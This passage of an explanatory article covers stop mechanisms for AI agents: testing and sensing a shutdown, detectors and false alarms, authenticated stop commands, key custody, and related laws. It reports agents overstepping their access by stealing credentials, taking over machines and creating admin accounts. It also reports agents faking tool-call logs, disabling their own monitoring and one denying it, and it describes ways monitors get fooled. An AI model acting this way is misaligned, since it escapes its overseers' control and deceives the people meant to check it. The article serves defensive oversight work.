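Testing the tunnel shows that STOP can reach the controller, but the company has to test the whole path to learn whether orders stop. It could agree a time with its suppliers, let the agent start a sub-agent and a scheduled script, and send STOP from the operator's usual laptop. It could then watch for an hour or more, long enough for tokens to expire and for the hosting service to restart the server if it is going to.

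How often to repeat the test depends on how often parts fail unnoticed. Suppose that hidden faults occur at a rate of λ per year, and that staff test the path every T years and repair whatever they find at once. A fault is equally likely to occur at any time between tests, so it lasts for half the interval on average. The share of time in which the path doesn't work is then approximately

λ × T / 2

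If a hidden fault occurs once every ten years on average, an annual test leaves the path broken about 5% of the time, and a monthly test about 0.4%. These figures assume the test covers the whole path. If 40% of the faults affect the relay, and staff never open it during tests because that would interrupt work, those faults accumulate. Over the first five years, the path would then be broken about 12% of the time on average, even with an annual test of everything else.

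The formula covers only accidental faults. An attacker, or an agent that knew the timetable, could tamper with the controller just after a test, so the company also needs to check the controller's program and settings between tests.

Confirmation that the agent has stopped has to come from a sensor that the agent can't influence. A server's message that it is shutting down doesn't qualify, nor does the agent harness's report that it has aborted a command. Even the controller's acknowledgement may show only that it told the relay to open, and relay contacts can weld together so that current keeps flowing.

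Each cut needs its own measurement:

- For power, a meter on the server's supply cable shows whether the server is still drawing current.
- For the network, a counter on the switch outside the server shows whether packets are still leaving it.
- For model access, the provider's usage records show whether requests are still arriving under the company's key.
- For credentials, a test program can keep making a harmless request with a token issued before the stop, until the service refuses it.

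In the timeline, the meter would have shown success at 14:10, but the test program would have kept getting through until 15:00. The supplier's list of orders would also have revealed the script, even if nobody at the company remembered that the agent had created it. No meter at the company can detect a copy on a machine the company doesn't know about. The company depends on outsiders, such as Hugging Face's security team, to find such a copy and to know whom to call.

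## Who decides to send the command, and who else could send it?

Even a fully tested control path can't stop an agent until somebody sends the command. In the Hugging Face incident, most of the delay came before anyone decided to stop the agents. According to OpenAI's published timeline, a security tool raised an alert about unusual use of credentials at 12:03 UTC on 19 July 2026. Staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents stole more credentials, read 956 stored secrets, took over one of the machines that the company's package store ran on, and created an administrator account.

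There had been earlier signs too, and a better tunnel would not have changed how OpenAI responded to them. In late May an internal team saw an agent posting to an improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access, but OpenAI says that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know what this meant. Casar (2026), a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to the company that its systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, and that the evaluations were allowed to continue both times.

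### The thirty-minute rule

OpenAI has since changed its procedure. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects something worrying. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have a separate 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

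An agent could therefore run for about an hour after the system first detected it without anyone breaking the rule. That hour doesn't include the time it takes to carry out the pause. Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, points out that OpenAI has published no figure for the total time between the first alert and the agent stopping.

The most useful part of the rule is that it pauses the agent when the staff are unsure about an alert. Without the rule, the agent tends to keep running while people investigate. If the alert of 19 July had counted as one of the most serious, and nobody had been able to dismiss it, the pause would have been due at 12:33, before the agents stole the additional credentials at 14:43.

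The rule only works if somebody answers the page. OpenAI is also working on a heartbeat mechanism that automatically ends an evaluation when the paged staff don't respond within a short time.

On 10 August, Casar and other members of Congress had asked OpenAI about its safeguards. The company's reply, which Casar dates to 31 August, became public in early September. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the lawmakers its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities". A week earlier, OpenAI had said its end goal was "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It hasn't published a date for these procedures or said which issues would count as severe.

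### A person or an automatic trigger

The case for automating the decision is speed, because an agent can do a great deal in half an hour and the person who gets the page may be asleep. People can also be misled by what they see. Casar writes that outside investigators found agents in the Hugging Face incident faking records of their tool calls and trying to alter logs, and that none of roughly 1,200 agents alerted a human. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers rather than the programs that graded their work, but a falsified log can still mislead a person even if the agent meant it for a program.

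The difficulty is that, at OpenAI, a trained model would decide whether to send STOP. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers before any human response: probes that read a model's internal activity, a model that reviews what they flag, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. If the last layer could send STOP by itself, learned components would make the entire decision.

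OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI also says it used what it learned from the investigation to make the system better at catching this kind of behaviour, so the incident is no longer a fair test. The system also relies partly on the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes research showing that this text doesn't always reflect a model's real goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told the magazine that the company had designed its training to reduce that risk.

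Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks designed for the test. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only 8 every time. An agent may also interfere with the monitoring itself. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had weakened its internal monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied it.

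False alarms are the other half of the problem. Suppose a company's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day, of which one is harmful. A detector catches a harmful task 90% of the time and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day it raises about 10 false alarms and 0.9 true ones, so the chance that a given alarm is real is

0.9 / (0.9 + 10) ≈ 8%

Eleven out of twelve of these alarms are false, so a person who checks them may start to dismiss them too quickly. An automatic trigger would avoid this problem, but it would interrupt ten harmless tasks a day.

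Whether that is acceptable depends on the same comparison as stopping on a lost link, between the likely harm from carrying on and the likely harm from a needless stop. If the alarm has about an 8% chance of being real and takes 30 minutes to check, pausing at once is better when a needless pause does less harm than about 2.7 minutes of misbehaviour. The purchasing agent easily meets this condition, even with a mediocre detector, but a robotaxi on an expressway might not.

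The detector's permissions also matter. If it can only add a way of stopping the agent, the operator can still send STOP when the detector misses something and RESUME when it raises a false alarm. If STOP needed the detector's agreement to take effect, an agent that fooled the detector would also prevent the operator from stopping it. Letting the detector send RESUME would be just as bad.

Even a detector that can only stop the agent gives strangers some power over it. Text in a supplier's email might set off a detector that reads the purchasing agent's inputs, just as spoken warnings halted Steinberg and Gal's robot.

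Some automatic triggers need no learned part. A fixed rule, like the trade counter in Redpanda's gateway, could pause the purchasing agent when the day's spending passes a limit. Engineers can check such a rule completely. But it will miss an agent that does harm within its limits, so companies also want learned detectors.

### Stop commands that anyone could send

An attacker who can send a stop command can use it to disrupt the system it controls. In August 2023, false radio signals stopped more than 20 trains in north-western Poland. Polish trains brake automatically when they receive a certain series of tones over an analogue radio channel. The signal has no authentication, so imitated tones work just as they did on AT&T's old telephone exchanges. The police arrested two men within days. According to the railway, the passengers were never in danger, and traffic resumed within hours.

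The design is open because a driver who sees a lorry stuck on a crossing needs to halt every train nearby, whoever operates it, and has no time to log in. If each radio needed a valid key, an expired key could block a genuine warning. The emergency button on a factory machine has no lock for the same reason. But someone has to stand next to the machine to press its button, whereas anyone within range can send a radio signal, and a command over the internet can come from anywhere. Leaving a stop command open is harder to justify when people can send it from farther away.

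American freight trains had a similar flaw for much longer. The driver can apply the emergency brakes at the rear of the train by sending a radio signal to a device on the last wagon. In July 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned that this radio link had no authentication (CVE-2025-1727) and relied on a checksum, a short value calculated from the message. A checksum reveals accidental errors, but anyone who knows the method can calculate a correct one for their own message. Calculating the tags in TLS also requires a secret key.

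CISA said that an attacker could stop a train suddenly or interfere with its brakes, though the agency knew of no attacks. Neil Smith, one of the researchers CISA credited, said he first reported the problem in 2012. The railway industry planned to start replacing the equipment in 2026. Tens of thousands of devices need replacing, which helps explain why adding authentication to a finished system is so slow.

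In the third case, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported in March 2025 that the Go1, a robot dog made by the Chinese company Unitree, contained an undocumented remote-access tunnel. When the robot went online, the tunnel connected it to another company's servers, and anyone with the right key could use that connection to take complete control of the robot (CVE-2025-2894). Unitree said that hackers had illegally obtained the management key, and that it had changed the key and shut down the tunnel service.

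Authentication would have defeated the false signals in Poland and would keep outsiders from exploiting the American flaw. It wouldn't stop anyone from jamming the radio or stealing a genuine transmitter with a key inside. The Go1 had a form of authentication, but one key gave access to the whole fleet, so stealing it exposed every robot that was online. If each robot had its own key, each stolen key would have exposed only one robot.

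Better keys also would not have addressed the owners' other complaint, that Unitree could get in without their knowledge, because the robot's software treated the company as a legitimate user.

In December 2023 the security research group Dragon Sector reported that another set of Polish trains, made by Newag, contained code that kept them from starting after a long stay in a competitor's workshop. Newag denied responsibility and sued the researchers. If the researchers are right, cryptography could not have protected the railways that bought the trains, because the lock was in the manufacturer's genuine software.

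### NVIDIA's objection

Switches built into chips raise this problem on a much larger scale. In August 2025, members of Congress wanted exported AI chips to report their location, and Chinese regulators had just summoned NVIDIA over suspected backdoors in a chip it sold in China. That month NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote publicly that the company's chips have no kill switches or backdoors and shouldn't have any.

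Reber mainly argues that a permanent control in the hardware is a single point of failure. Anyone who finds a flaw in it or obtains its keys gains power over every chip that contains it, and these chips are used in hospitals and scientific research as well as for chatbots. He also argues that customers abroad would stop trusting American technology. He compares a built-in kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, but he accepts features such as a smartphone's remote wipe because the owner chooses to use them.

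He cites the precedent of the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones that the US government introduced in 1993. The government kept a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, so that investigators with legal authority could listen to calls. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption while evading the government's access, and the project soon failed.

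The flaw Blaze found in Clipper let users escape the control but didn't let outsiders seize it. Clipper is therefore good evidence that designers get such mechanisms wrong and can't easily repair them once they are built into chips, but weaker evidence that hackers would take over a kill switch. The Go1 is a better example of that risk.

Supporters of hardware controls reply that a switch does not have to be secret or universal. Axios describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, for chips that need a valid licence to operate. CNAS argued that this requires no secret monitoring or insecure backdoor. It noted that versions of the technology already exist but would need hardening against skilled attackers. It added that countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate so that all cutting-edge chips had the technology.

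Another reply is that the single point of failure partly exists already. Modern AI chips load only firmware that their manufacturer has signed, so a thief with the signing key might be able to disable them with a false update. A kill switch would add a second such key, which increases an existing danger but doesn't create a new kind. Designs like the one with thousands of separate security blocks try to reduce that danger.

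NVIDIA's commercial interest in selling chips abroad doesn't make Reber wrong about the engineering. His objection is strongest against a switch that someone other than the owner controls and the owner can't remove. It barely applies to an operator's tunnel to its own agent. NVIDIA now sells Sentry, which can cut off an agent, but the customer decides whether to install it and who may use it.

### Keeping the keys

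The company with the purchasing agent needs to decide where to keep the key that signs STOP and RESUME. If the key is a file on the operator's laptop, malicious software can copy it without the operator noticing.

A hardware security module prevents this, as does a smaller device such as a smart card or USB security key. The device generates the private key and never releases it. The laptop sends the device a message and gets back a signature. A thief therefore has to steal the device itself, and the operator can notice that it is gone and have its certificate revoked. Many devices also require a PIN or a touch before they sign.

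The Hugging Face incident illustrates a limit of this protection. OpenAI reports that on 13 July the agents ran code inside its package store, stole the key the store used to sign access tokens, and forged an administrator's credentials. If the key had been in a hardware module, the agents couldn't have taken it, but they might still have been able to get signatures from the module while they controlled the store. Once removed from the store, they couldn't have signed anything new.

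Malicious software on the operator's laptop could display STOP while sending RESUME to the signing device. If the device has its own small screen, the operator can check the command before the device signs it.

A key that nobody can copy has no backup, so if the company's only device breaks during an emergency, nobody can send STOP. Several operators therefore need their own devices, which gives attackers more devices to steal.

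### Approval by several people

A company can make a stolen device less useful by requiring more than one person to approve a command. The controller then acts only if it receives valid signatures from at least k of n people. Suppose there are three operators, that each one's key has a 1% chance of being stolen, and that the thefts are independent. Each operator takes 10 minutes on average to respond to a page, and someone who hasn't responded yet is always equally likely to do so in the next minute. The average wait for k approvals is then

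10 × (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1)) minutes

| Approvals needed | Chance that a thief has enough keys | Average wait | Chance of still waiting after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 3% | 3.3 minutes | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 8.3 minutes | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0001% | 18.3 minutes | 14% |

Going from one approval to two makes misuse a hundred times less likely and adds a five-minute delay. Requiring all three is a poor tradeoff, because one operator on a flight can block the command. The figures for theft are optimistic, because three colleagues who use the same kind of laptop and receive the same convincing phishing email may have their keys stolen at the same time.

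If a RESUME has to wait the extra minutes for a second approval, the purchasing agent sits idle, but if a STOP has to wait, the agent keeps spending money. It therefore makes sense to let any one operator send STOP, but to require two to send RESUME or to change the controller's software or its list of operators. A dishonest employee could then halt the agent but not restart it.

That arrangement assumes that a needless stop does little harm. An employee who could halt a whole fleet of robotaxis without anyone else's approval could block a city's streets. One solution is to require more approvals for larger actions. According to Axios, the software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account. One person on duty could reasonably have the authority to halt any of the first three, while halting a company's account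 would need a second approval.

Somebody also has to hold that authority when it is needed. Goryachev says that security managers often ask him who may turn off an agent that goes wrong at 11 p.m. on a Saturday. If only a manager who isn't on call may do it, the company will have to wait for that manager, however fast its tunnel is. OpenAI has promised to settle in advance who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve its return.

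### What laws and bills ask for

Governments have begun to seek a role in the decision. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would require developers of powerful AI systems to be able to shut them down, and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain incidents. According to *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026), developers might instead have to slow or suspend a system. The bill was before the House Committee on Homeland Security in early September and had not become law by December.

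Under the bill, the secretary would order a shutdown and the company would carry it out, so the government wouldn't need its own key. This avoids much of Reber's objection, but the response would be slower and would depend on the company obeying. Reuters, Goryachev and The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) all describe the power to order a shutdown, but none mentions a requirement for an independent channel.

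McEachran describes two later American proposals. The Stop Rogue AI Act of 15 September would have the standards agency NIST write standards and guidelines for controlling agents. The AI Emergency Button Act of 24 September came from the Republican Tom Kean. If Congress ever wants a separate control channel, NIST's standards would be a natural place to set out the details.

Feldgoise and colleagues, who sort shutdown mechanisms by level, also count Senate bill 5417 and an executive order by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, among recent moves towards mandatory kill switches. Newsom issued the order on 18 September 2026 to speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of a kill switch. A governor's order directs state agencies, so binding private developers would normally require further legislation. In their summary, Feldgoise and colleagues define kill switches by their effect,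 which is to interrupt a system quickly or restrict what it does. By that definition, a command typed into a chat window would count if the agent obeyed it.

The European Union's AI Act is more specific about the people who oversee a system. Article 14 requires that humans can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Overseers must be able to interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. This bias is just as relevant to someone who checks a learned detector's alarms. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

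Article 14 requires at least two qualified people to separately confirm a remote identification based on faces or other biometric features before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. This puts the delay in the right place, because it holds up action against a person and not a command to stop the system.

Article 14 doesn't require an independent channel. A working stop button inside the agent's own program could satisfy the wording, and so could a relay at the end of a tunnel. The EU's machinery rules specify in more detail how a stop must behave, but they don't cover an agent on a rented server. Article 14 probably doesn't cover the purchasing agent either, since ordering supplies isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed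 postponing it to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Since 2 August 2026, a different power, under Article 93, has allowed the Commission to require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it or recall it from the EU market. According to The Next Web, outsiders don't know whether the Commission has done so. The power concerns what a company offers for sale, and OpenAI says the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was an internal one it had never placed on the market. It is therefore unclear whether even the Act's duty to report serious incidents applied to that model.
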